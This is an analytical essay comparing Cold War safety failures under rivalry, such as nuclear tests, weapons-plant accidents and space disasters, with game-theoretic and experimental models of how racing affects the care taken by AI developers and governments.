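*It's The 70th Anniversary Of The Castle Bravo Nuclear Test* (Pierce, 2024) recounts that planners expected the bomb to yield about six megatons. But its designers had warned 11 days before the test that 15 was possible. At midnight before the test, the most pessimistic forecast had winds blowing towards Rongelap, but officers judged them too slow to matter. Kunkle and Ristvet, who worked for a weapons laboratory and a defence agency, defend that judgement. They argue that the fallout came from much higher up and would have reached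 the islands even at the expected yield.

The device was ready on 27 and 28 February, when the wind was better, but the commander had orders not to fire before 1 March. In this case, the rigid timetable did harm by delaying the firing.

After the Bravo test, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told the press that the wind had shifted, although the task force's forecasters said their forecast had been essentially right. The AEC carried out five more tests in the series and cancelled two others it no longer needed. Anger over Bravo spread well beyond the Marshall Islands and added to the pressure for a test ban.

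### Fallout over the United States

After the first atomic test in 1945, the Manhattan Project's medical chief, Stafford Warren, recommended holding future tests at least 150 miles from any population. Makhijani (2022), in *US testing at the Nevada Test Site*, notes that the government disregarded this advice when it chose Nevada.

The race influenced the decision to test in Nevada more clearly than it did the failure to evacuate Rongelap. In March 1949 the AEC decided against a test site on the American mainland except in a national emergency. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August, and the Korean War began the next June, tying up the ships and aircraft needed for Pacific tests. Truman approved the Nevada site on 18 December 1950, and testing began five weeks later. Officials told local people in a flyer that they were in no danger outside the bombing range.

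The wind carried fallout across the country, and rain brought it down on pastures. Cows ate the grass and passed radioactive iodine-131 into their milk, which most families drank fresh from nearby farms.

*Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy* (Meyers, 2021) estimates how many Americans died from nuclear test fallout. It uses the National Cancer Institute's county-by-county records of iodine-131 from the tests of 1951 to 1958 to compare death rates in counties that had just received their first heavy fallout with rates in counties that had not yet received heavy fallout. After heavy fallout, there were about 0.29 more deaths a year per 1,000 residents, a rise of roughly 3 percent over the average of about 10. Deaths from car accidents and influenza, which fallout should not affect, barely changed.

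Meyers calculates that this adds up to about 360,000 deaths over ten years, including 81,000 from cancer. A second model, based on average fallout over five-year periods, gives 88,000 to 280,000 deaths, depending on its details. An early draft, Meyers (2017), gave 330,000 to 441,000. Later that year, Quartz's *US nuclear tests killed far more civilians than we knew* (2017) reported a toll seven to 14 times an earlier estimate, which it mistakenly described as 49,000 cancer deaths. The scientists who made that estimate were counting cases of thyroid cancer, which most patients survive, and they put deaths from other cancers at up to 12,000.

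More than three-quarters of the deaths in Meyers's largest estimate are not from cancer. Radiation may damage the heart and the immune system, but researchers have little other evidence that such low doses kill so many people so soon. An unmeasured difference between the counties could explain part of the increase. *Long-Run Effect of Radiation Exposure on Mortality* (2024), which uses records of individual deaths, also finds that fallout shortened lives. A toll in the tens of thousands is plausible, but the higher figures depend on a medical effect that nobody has explained.

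Nevada was still one of the safer places to test on the mainland. Meyers used an air pollution model to rank 3,100 counties by how many people downwind a test there would expose to fallout, and the Nevada site ranked 39th lowest. Tests at the other mainland sites that officials considered would have exposed 1.6 to 5.5 times as many people. Officials seem to have tried to limit the harm once they decided to test at home. From 1963, a treaty confined American and Soviet tests to underground sites.

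### Two accidents in a fortnight

The world's first two serious nuclear accidents happened at weapons plants less than two weeks apart in the autumn of 1957 (Davies, 2017, *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*).

The first was at Mayak, near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals, where the Soviet Union made plutonium. On 29 September a tank of liquid waste exploded after its cooling system failed. The authorities moved about 10,000 people, many of them only after months of exposure. Managers already knew their waste was dangerous, because from 1949 the plant had poured it into the Techa River, from which villagers drank.

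Stalin's demand for a bomb explains why Mayak opened before it had a safe way to store waste. It explains the 1957 accident less well, because by then the Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for eight years and had had time to repair a cooling system. Moscow did not admit the accident until 1989. The CIA learned of it within a few years but also said nothing publicly.

The second accident was at Windscale in north-west England, where two reactors made plutonium for British bombs. Daxue Sun describes how the American hydrogen bomb put pressure on British scientists to produce their own. That required tritium, which the reactors were not designed to make. Engineers had also trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel cartridges to produce more plutonium.

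On 10 October workers found one reactor on fire. The deputy manager, Tom Tuohy, climbed the building to look down into the reactor. He testified that the staff were "quite honestly frightened" of using water because it could cause a hydrogen explosion (quoted in Lowry 2017). They used it as a last resort, and it put out the fire. The official historian, Lorna Arnold, could not establish whether the fire began in a uranium cartridge or one for making tritium, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The link between the hydrogen bomb and the fire is therefore plausible but unproven.

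The damage could have been far worse without the chimney filters, which caught much of the radioactive dust. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on adding them late in construction, and colleagues had mocked them as "Cockcroft's Folly".

After the Windscale reactor released radiation, the authorities had to destroy milk from 200 square miles of farmland. EBSCO's *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation* notes that Prime Minister Harold Macmillan kept the full official report secret. Macmillan wanted the United States to share its nuclear secrets and feared that the report would discourage Congress from agreeing. Britain was seeking standing with its ally as well as competing against the Soviet Union. Britain closed both Windscale reactors, and in 1959 Parliament created an inspectorate for commercial reactors.

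### A race against missiles that did not exist

After Sputnik, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962, far more than the United States expected to have. Politicians called the predicted difference the missile gap, and Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

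By September 1961 analysts with satellite photographs had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was even lower. The United States was ahead. But Kennedy had already sped up the Polaris submarine programme and expanded the capacity to build Minuteman missiles, and the country went on to deploy 1,000 Minutemen. McNamara said in 1967 that with better information it would not have needed so large an arsenal. Bad intelligence cannot fully explain the build-up, which continued after the estimate fell, with strong support from Congress and the Air Force.

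Khrushchev needed missiles to match his boasts. The few in service took many hours to prepare for launch, and the new R-16 was meant to replace them. On 23 October 1960, as crews prepared the first R-16 for a test flight, electrical faults let propellant into the engine lines. The safe course was to drain the rocket and return it to the workshop, which would have taken weeks.

Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the missile forces, ordered repairs on the fuelled rocket and sat in a chair near it to hurry the work along. The next day the second-stage engine fired while people were still working around the launch pad. At least 74 died, including Nedelin.

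Memoirs by Soviet engineers describe heavy pressure from Moscow to launch the R-16 before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November. The inquiry found that managers had been overconfident, but it punished nobody. Engineers changed the control system and allowed fewer people near a fuelled rocket, and the R-16 flew successfully within four months. The Soviet press reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash.

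This is the clearest case of an official accepting a known danger to save time. It was also partly self-inflicted, because Khrushchev's bluff about the gap drove the American build-up that Soviet engineers were rushing to match.

### Bombers kept in the air

American generals feared that a surprise missile attack would destroy their bombers on the ground. From 1961 they kept about a dozen B-52s loaded with hydrogen bombs in the air at all times. The flights continued for years and required daily refueling in the air.

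On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares in Spain, killing seven airmen. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium over fields. The navy took almost three months to recover another bomb from the sea. Defense Secretary McNamara wanted to end the alert flights, but military chiefs persuaded the government to continue a smaller number. On 21 January 1968 a cabin fire brought down another B-52 near the American base at Thule in Greenland, killing one man and again spreading plutonium. The Air Force then stopped flying nuclear weapons on routine alert.

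The danger came from constant readiness rather than from either crew hurrying to beat a Soviet crew. A small chance of an accident on each flight became a large chance over thousands of flights.

Researchers disagree about whether good management can prevent serious accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that they are unavoidable in some systems, because the parts interact in ways nobody foresees and are "tightly coupled", so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Other researchers, who had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, thought that training, backup equipment and a habit of learning from mistakes could keep dangerous work safe.

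In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces. He found a long series of near misses in the archives, although he had expected the record to support the optimists because the forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear. The sabotage alarm set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. In Montana the same week, crews rushed the first Minuteman missiles into service by working around a safeguard against unauthorised launch.

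Sagan found that backups could add dangers. The B-52 that crashed near Thule was there partly to watch over the base's early-warning radar. If it had hit the radar and its bombs had exploded, the accident might have looked to commanders in the United States like the start of a Soviet attack. Sagan also found that officers hid mistakes to protect their careers, so their organisations failed to learn from them.

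No accident caused a nuclear explosion, which optimists can count as a success, but in several cases luck seems to have mattered as much as design. Rivalry made the system more tightly coupled, in Perrow's terms, because forces that must respond within minutes have little time to catch a mistake.

### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

On 27 January 1967 a fire killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee in their capsule during a launch rehearsal. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen, in which nylon and Velcro burn fiercely. The hatch opened inwards and took at least 90 seconds to remove.

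NASA had flown safely with pure oxygen for years, and it classed the rehearsal as non-hazardous because the rocket held no fuel. But a manager at General Electric had warned NASA about fire the previous September, and a 1965 review had criticised the capsule manufacturer's work. The flight director Gene Kranz recalled telling colleagues they had been "too gung ho about the schedule". The astronaut Frank Borman told Congress that a failure of imagination had caused the fire. Both may be right, since people working to a deadline have less time to imagine what could go wrong.

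NASA stopped crewed flights for 20 months. Engineers fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, removed flammable material and changed the cabin air used on the ground. NASA still landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969, ahead of both the Soviet Union and Kennedy's deadline.

The Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1 on 23 April 1967, three months after America's Apollo 1 fire. Two uncrewed test flights had gone badly wrong, and a third rocket had caught fire on the pad. Officials wanted a success in the revolution's fiftieth year, after two years without a Soviet crewed flight. In orbit, a solar panel failed to open. The parachute then failed during the descent, killing the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov. Soviet engineers flew several uncrewed tests before sending anyone up again, 18 months later.

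Both sides paused, so it is hard to say how much the American delay hurt its position in the race. NASA might have felt less free to stop if Soyuz 1 had succeeded. Skipping tests did not help the Soviet Union, whose Moon rocket, the N1, failed in all four of its launches. Soviet engineers had never fired the rocket's complete first stage on a test stand, because building the stand would have taken too much time and money.

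### Was it speed or secrecy?

Schedule pressure can erode safety even without a superpower race. NASA lost seven astronauts when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 and seven more on Columbia in 2003, though no rival was about to beat it to a goal either time. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers warned that cold could stiffen the rubber seals in its booster rockets. After Columbia's launch, managers turned down requests for pictures of the wing that falling foam had struck. Both inquiries found that schedule pressure had played a part. In the 1980s it came from promises to customers and Congress, and later from a deadline for the space station.

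The Soviet record suggests that secrecy was another cause. In March 1961 Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee cosmonaut, burned to death in a test chamber filled with oxygen-rich air. Moscow kept his death secret for 25 years, so NASA could not learn from it, though NASA also missed the danger after oxygen fires of its own. Chernobyl's staff were generating electricity and not racing anyone, but in 1986 the operators did not know that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power, a fault specialists had discovered years earlier.

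The race still bears some of the blame for the harm secrecy did, because rivalry was one reason for the secrecy. Strauss's story about the wind, Macmillan's suppressed report and the AEC's assurances in Nevada all came from democracies protecting weapons programmes. But journalists, courts and legislators in those countries could eventually force the facts out. Soviet citizens had no such means, and their government would probably have hidden industrial accidents even without a Cold War.

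### Locks on the bombs

Rivalry also led to new safety devices. By 1960 the United States had placed thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some on allied aircraft guarded by a few American soldiers. Members of Congress who inspected them worried that an ally, a thief or a rogue officer could use one. Engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory, developed the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming the weapon. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in Europe, and officials spoke openly about the idea so that the Soviet Union might copy it.

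The locks reduced a danger that the arms race had created, so they don't show that rivalry made the world safer overall. They also did nothing to prevent accidents like the Palomares crash, which required other safeguards, such as explosives that don't go off on impact. And some commanders resisted anything that might slow a launch. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said the Air Force kept the Minuteman launch codes set to a row of zeros until 1977, which the Air Force denies.

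Still, a government can improve safety during a rivalry when doing so barely slows it down, or when the danger threatens its own control. Kennedy, for example, did not want a sergeant or an ally to start a nuclear war, whatever the Soviet Union did.

### What a list of disasters leaves out

We remember these cases because they went wrong. In December 1968, NASA sent three astronauts around the Moon on a rocket that had never carried people and had suffered engine failures on its previous flight, partly because of intelligence that the Soviet Union might send cosmonauts around the Moon first. The mission, Apollo 8, succeeded, so histories of accidents rarely include it, even though managers accepted a serious risk partly because of the race.

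A fair test would compare accident rates with and without a race, but there are too few accidents. NASA flew 27 crewed missions from 1961 to 1972 and had one fatal accident, the Apollo 1 fire. The shuttle flew 135 missions and had two. That is about 3.7 percent against 1.5 percent, which seems to count against the race. But suppose the early missions had been exactly as safe as the shuttle. The chance of at least one fatal accident in 27 flights would still have been:

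1 − (133/135)²⁷ ≈ 0.33

A gap like this could easily be luck, and the early spacecraft were also newer and less well understood.

The documents are more informative than the rates. They show that the race led directly to testing in Nevada, Nedelin's repairs on a fuelled rocket and the bomber patrols. They show a weaker link for Apollo 1 and the failure to evacuate Rongelap, where false confidence mattered at least as much. They cannot show how often officials under the same pressure refused to take a risk, because a sensibly postponed launch seldom leads to an inquiry.

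## Why would a race make developers less careful, and when would it not?

Researchers can build a simple model of a race and change one assumption at a time to work out when a developer gains by cutting its safety margin. Historians cannot do this with a real race, for example by rerunning the Moon race with a bigger American lead to see whether NASA would have taken more care. The models cannot measure how dangerous AI is, because researchers choose the level of danger when they build them.

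### A race on paper

Most later work builds on a model from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which a journal published in 2016. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The teams could be companies or countries, and they follow these rules:

- Each team has a capability, *c*, which is how fast it could develop AI if it took no precautions.
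- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if it builds an AI that works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds an AI that works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival.

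A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.4. Each knows the other's capability, and their enmity is 1. If A chooses complete safety, it scores 0.5. B can then win by choosing a safety level just under 0.9, which gives it a nearly 90 percent chance of success instead of certain defeat. A responds by lowering its own safety, B lowers its safety again, and this continues until A's safety is 0.1. A now scores 1.4, and B could match that only by taking no precautions at all, which would make a disaster certain. So A wins, with a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster.

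Now give B a capability of only 0.9, so that A leads by 0.6. The trimming stops when A's safety reaches 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. The general rule, up to a maximum of 1, is:

winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity

Halving the enmity to 0.5 would therefore double A's safety to 0.2 in the close race and make A completely safe in the other. B would be less desperate to win because it would gain something from A's success.

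These results are so grim partly because a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. Most governments would presumably rather let a rival win than see their own citizens die, which puts their enmity below 1. But leaders may not think this way under pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. When Treasury Secretary Bessent said that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead, he was describing an enmity close to 1.

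Teams can also lower their enmity by agreeing to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the race model with a promise by every company to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner gives half to causes that all the companies value as highly as their own profits, enmity effectively falls from 1 to 0.5. Companies often gain from signing, and they have most reason to sign when the race is most dangerous. But the promise would be hard to enforce, because a company that won so large a prize might be powerful enough to refuse to pay. Two countries could make a similar bargain, but no court could hold the winner to it.

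### Why knowing more about a rival can raise the risk

In the examples above, both teams knew their own capability and their rival's. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, for teams whose capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 2.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
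|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Two teams that know nothing, not even their own capability, have no reason to start cutting safety. If one of them cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by only half a point, because the cut changes who wins only when the two are almost level. The cut also cancels out that gain by making a disaster one point more likely in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway.

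Once both teams can see each other's capabilities, they know when the race is close. With an enmity of 1, the leader cuts its safety whenever its lead is below 1, which happens three times in four. A team that discovers a huge lead cannot offset these cuts by being extra careful, because it would have chosen complete safety even without knowing its lead.

This does not mean ignorance is always safer, because the teams in the model may lack information but never believe anything false. After Sputnik, American leaders believed in a Soviet missile lead that did not exist, and they sped up because of it.

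### When developers can slow down and speed up again

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its safety level only once, but real developers can slow down, watch their rivals and change their minds. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents how much researchers know about making AI safe, rises steadily but more slowly than a company can advance at full speed. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. When either goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits.

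Suppose a year of racing raises a company's profits by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. The threshold rises half as fast as a racing company does, and the risk above it is the same every year. If both companies race instead of keeping to the threshold, each adds 5 points to its annual profit growth, which is half of the difference between 20 and 10. A company that holds back alone gives up 10 points, or half of 20. Fudenberg and Koh's results then depend on how the yearly risk of disaster compares with these two figures:

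- Below 5 percent, the companies race. The extra profit is worth the risk even when both of them take it.
- Between 5 and 10 percent, they may race or hold back. Each will hold back if it expects the other to, and race if it expects a race.
- Above 10 percent, permanent racing breaks down, because a company in the lead gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

Even the low-risk case endangers the public. A 4 percent annual risk of disaster adds up to about a 55 percent chance over 20 years of racing. The companies accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, they would hold back at lower levels of risk.

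Restraint is also easier to start early. A leader only a little above the threshold may pause while its rival and the safety research catch up, but a leader far above it would face a long wait that is itself dangerous, so it prefers to keep racing.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because labs use new models internally before releasing them. During that delay, a company can speed up unseen and gain a lasting lead before its rival finds out. The companies can tolerate a longer delay when the danger is greater. In the example above, if they discount future profits by 15 percent a year, they can keep holding back with a delay of nearly five years when the yearly risk is 7 percent, but only about one year when it is 5.5 percent. These numbers are made up, but the example shows that secrecy does the most harm when the danger is barely large enough to make the companies hold back. Fudenberg and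 Koh suggest giving outside evaluators access to unreleased models, which would shorten the delay.

So information makes a race safer here and more dangerous in the earlier model. Developers in the earlier model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close gives them a reason to cut corners and no way to respond to what the rival does next. Here they keep choosing, so each can promise to slow down for as long as it sees the other doing the same. AI developers make new decisions every few months, which fits repeated choice better, although a final sprint towards a decisive system might be more like a single choice.

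### What a speed limit would change

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much faster companies go when they compete. Gan models three labs passing through a dangerous period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Getting through the period early improves a lab's chance of winning a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

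| | Racing | One speed rule for all three labs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power spent on capability | 50% | 0.06% |
| Length of the dangerous period | 18 months | 69 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 6% |

The racing figures are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs would devote half their computing power to capability. Gan then set the value of a head start so that the labs would choose to do this. The results are the figures for the common rule, which change with these inputs. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25 percent instead of 75, the rule lowers it to about 4 percent. If the chance in a race is below about 12 percent, no value of a head start makes the labs race as fast as Gan assumed.

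The two columns differ because the decision-makers count different things. Gan adds up the risks of all the months in the dangerous period and calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the total to be worthwhile. For the three labs as a group, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough. A single lab suffers from delay as much as the group does but bears only a third of the losses from the risk it creates, so it needs a reduction three times as large, or 0.75 points. It could also lose the prize to a faster competitor, which raises the reduction it needs by another 7.5 points. The group has no reason to hurry for the prize, since one of the three labs will win it whatever their speed.

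One careful lab achieves little by itself, because an accident at either of the other two would still destroy it. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the others cut theirs only from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That drop is about a quarter of the improvement that the common rule brings.

Gan finds, surprisingly, that publishing every discovery immediately would slow the labs as much as the common rule. If rivals learn of each advance right away, a lab cannot get ahead by making it, so the prize no longer gives labs a reason to rush. Each lab's research also moves all three on to more dangerous work, so each has to take all the added risk into account. Releasing a model with open weights falls well short of this, because the developer usually keeps some methods private and has a head start until the release. Gan also leaves out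 foreign rivals, who could use the published discoveries without publishing their own.

In Gan's model, safety audits reduce the risk less than a common speed rule does. The voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for audits but does not limit speed, and in the model it would not slow the race. Suppose audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent. The labs would put all the rest into capability research, because each month would now be less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to 54 percent, but under a common speed rule, the same share for safety would lower it to 4 percent.

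All this depends on delay making AI safer. Gan assumes that safety knowledge grows month by month, and that half of the usual growth would happen even if labs devoted no computing power to safety. If safety knowledge did not grow, a slower race would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and even the common rule would not slow the labs. The 69 months are best read as a sign that the labs as a group would want to go much more slowly than any of them would choose to alone.

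### Which game are the two governments playing?

People who think a pause is impossible usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In that game, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows that rivals face this dilemma only if a disaster would not be too harmful. In its model, two states can each race towards superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all economically useful work) or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which would be a catastrophe for both.

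The table shows the payoffs, calculated with their formulas, for one of two equally capable states. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 0. The columns give the harm from a catastrophe in the same units, so a harm of 4 means a catastrophe would be four times as bad as winning safely is good.

| | Catastrophe costs 1 | Costs 4 | Costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
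| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When the harm from a catastrophe is set at 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0.28 each instead of the 0.50 they would get if both paused. At 4, each state does better by matching its rival. Both pausing and both racing are then stable, and which one happens depends on whether the states trust each other. At 10, each state does better by pausing even if its rival races. By these formulas, the outcome depends on trust when the harm is between about 1.6 and about 8.9. Both thresholds fall if losing the race is less bad, for example because the loser shares in the benefits.

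In this model, a state that pauses takes every precaution but can still win, with an 18 percent chance against an equally capable rival that races. A state that stopped entirely would have no chance, so trust would be harder to build than the table implies. Two of the researchers also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. The paper's evidence that governments increasingly fear a catastrophe comes mostly from open letters, polls and summits in 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows concern, but not how leaders would weigh it against losing to a rival.

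Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They compare the competition to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to wander off should go after a rabbit. This is the trust game from the middle column of the table. For Babic and Wong, the stag represents the gains from trade in AI and from avoiding mistakes that neither government wants, such as an escalating crisis. They point out that one country can use an AI model without leaving less of it for others, as when Americans download DeepSeek's models.

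Their argument works well for chatbots and medical software. It is weaker for military power, since two rivals cannot both have an advantage over each other. The United States and China are probably playing several games at once. In trade and accident prevention, both can gain. At the frontier, the game depends on what leaders believe about catastrophe and defeat, which can differ between the two capitals. If Washington thinks it is in a stag hunt and Beijing thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, Beijing will race, and Washington will then have reason to race too.

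### How people behaved in a laboratory race

All these models assume that developers calculate correctly. The older evolutionary model in *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that they tend to copy whatever has been working for others. Safe developers spend resources on safety that unsafe ones save, while unsafe ones move faster but put themselves at some risk. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a version in which two teams also split the income from their early products in proportion to their speed.

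Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar game online. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs as competing technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more at once:

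| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Each game lasted at least five rounds, and every round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, far more than anyone could usually earn from the rounds. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything in a setback. The researchers set the maximum risk of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different pairs, and the actual risk depended on how often the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40 percent chance of a setback.

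Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and people who generally like taking risks to choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither hypothesis, and participants chose Unsafe frequently even when the maximum risk was 90 percent.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. When the race was tied and a player had just chosen Safe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Position also seemed to matter. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter.

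The paper's title overstates this second result. The result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it did not hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. The game's rules could also explain it. Setbacks affected only players who won or tied, so someone who expected to lose could choose Unsafe for the extra points at no risk, unlike a lab that gambles because it fears defeat.

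Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show that competition made people less careful. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. The finding that players tended to copy a rival's last move is more believable, because people do the same in many other repeated games. Copying can favour safety, since players who see a rival act with restraint are more likely to do so themselves.

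### Does a lead buy safety?

Anthropic and others argue that a secure American lead over China would leave time for caution. The models give this some support. In the first model, raising the lead from 0.1 to 0.6 cut the chance of disaster from 90 to 40 percent. In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, a state with a moderate lead (0.2 on their scale) prefers to pause once the harm from a catastrophe would reach 1.4, whatever its rival does. The state behind keeps racing until the harm would reach about 3.6. While only the trailing state races, the chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent when both race, because the careful leader will probably win.

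How a country gets its lead also matters. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader has to cut back on safety because the team behind is willing to take risks to overtake it, and that willingness grows with enmity. If chip controls doubled both the American lead and China's enmity, the leader's safety would stay the same, because it depends on the lead divided by the enmity. Fudenberg and Koh add that a leader may keep racing anyway if its systems are already far ahead of what researchers know how to make safe.

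A larger problem is that a country's lead over its rivals does not give any one of its companies a lead over the others. The three labs in Gan's model race even though the model contains no foreign rival. If the United States were two years ahead of China, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could still be within weeks of one another, and each would still have a reason to hurry. Even a lab with a year's lead over two others would have only a 55 percent chance of winning the prize in Gan's model, so it could not relax. An American lead would let the labs be more careful only if they agreed to slow down together or the US government made them.

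This is why it matters whether each model describes companies or states. Gan, Bova and colleagues, and Fudenberg and Koh all write about companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The laboratory participants also played companies. Roussel and colleagues and Babic and Wong write about states, and the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model could be either. A government can impose a speed limit on its own companies, as in Gan's common rule, but nobody can impose one on two great powers. None of these models has governments competing through companies that also compete with one another.

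### Would carelessness lose customers or wars?

Competition can also reward care. An airline loses customers after a crash, and a company that depends on AI will want a supplier it can trust. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this to matter more as AI makes work cheap to produce. They argue that checking the work then becomes the scarce and valuable part, and that companies that can guarantee their results will have an advantage that is hard to copy.

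But Catalini and colleagues also expect many companies to use AI systems that nobody has properly checked, because the company keeps the savings while other people bear much of the harm. Customers punish failures that they notice and that hurt them, but they are less likely to punish a lab for taking a small risk of a catastrophe that would affect everyone. Catalini and colleagues want the law to make companies pay for such harm so that they have a reason to care about it, although no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

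Armed forces have a similar reason to want weapons that work. The US Navy entered the Second World War with a torpedo that it had hardly tested with live warheads, partly to save money. The torpedo often ran too deep or failed to explode, and the navy took until late 1943 to correct all its faults. Careless development like this can lose a country battles, and in this case the failures became obvious only in combat. An army might test its AI thoroughly for reliability in battle and still neglect dangers that appear only when a system becomes much more capable.

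The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make war less likely. Her chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can reason, learn and plan across many fields. Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in the years before AGI arrives, when neither side knows what the other has or intends. Each may assume the worst and arm itself, which alarms the other. Similar uncertainty about nuclear weapons contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba from 1945 to 1962. Faster development would shorten this period, and governments could then use AGI to predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

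Kreps's argument works only if each side can see roughly how far the other has got, for example from test results and the amount of computing power in use. Kreps accepts that a government might keep its progress secret to gain an advantage. A race makes secrecy more tempting, so the speed Kreps wants could undermine the openness that is supposed to make that speed safe. Kreps also assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, predicts that AI will do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is nearer the truth, the uncertain period is already short, and going faster would not shorten it much.

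Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry will skimp on safety and security. He is mainly concerned with systems that fail or fall into the wrong hands, while Kreps is mainly concerned with wars that start by mistake. Faster development could make accidental wars less likely but increase the dangers that concern Brundage. To reduce both kinds of danger, a government would need to let its rival see what it was building and avoid rushing its own work.

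## Has the AI rivalry cut into safety so far?

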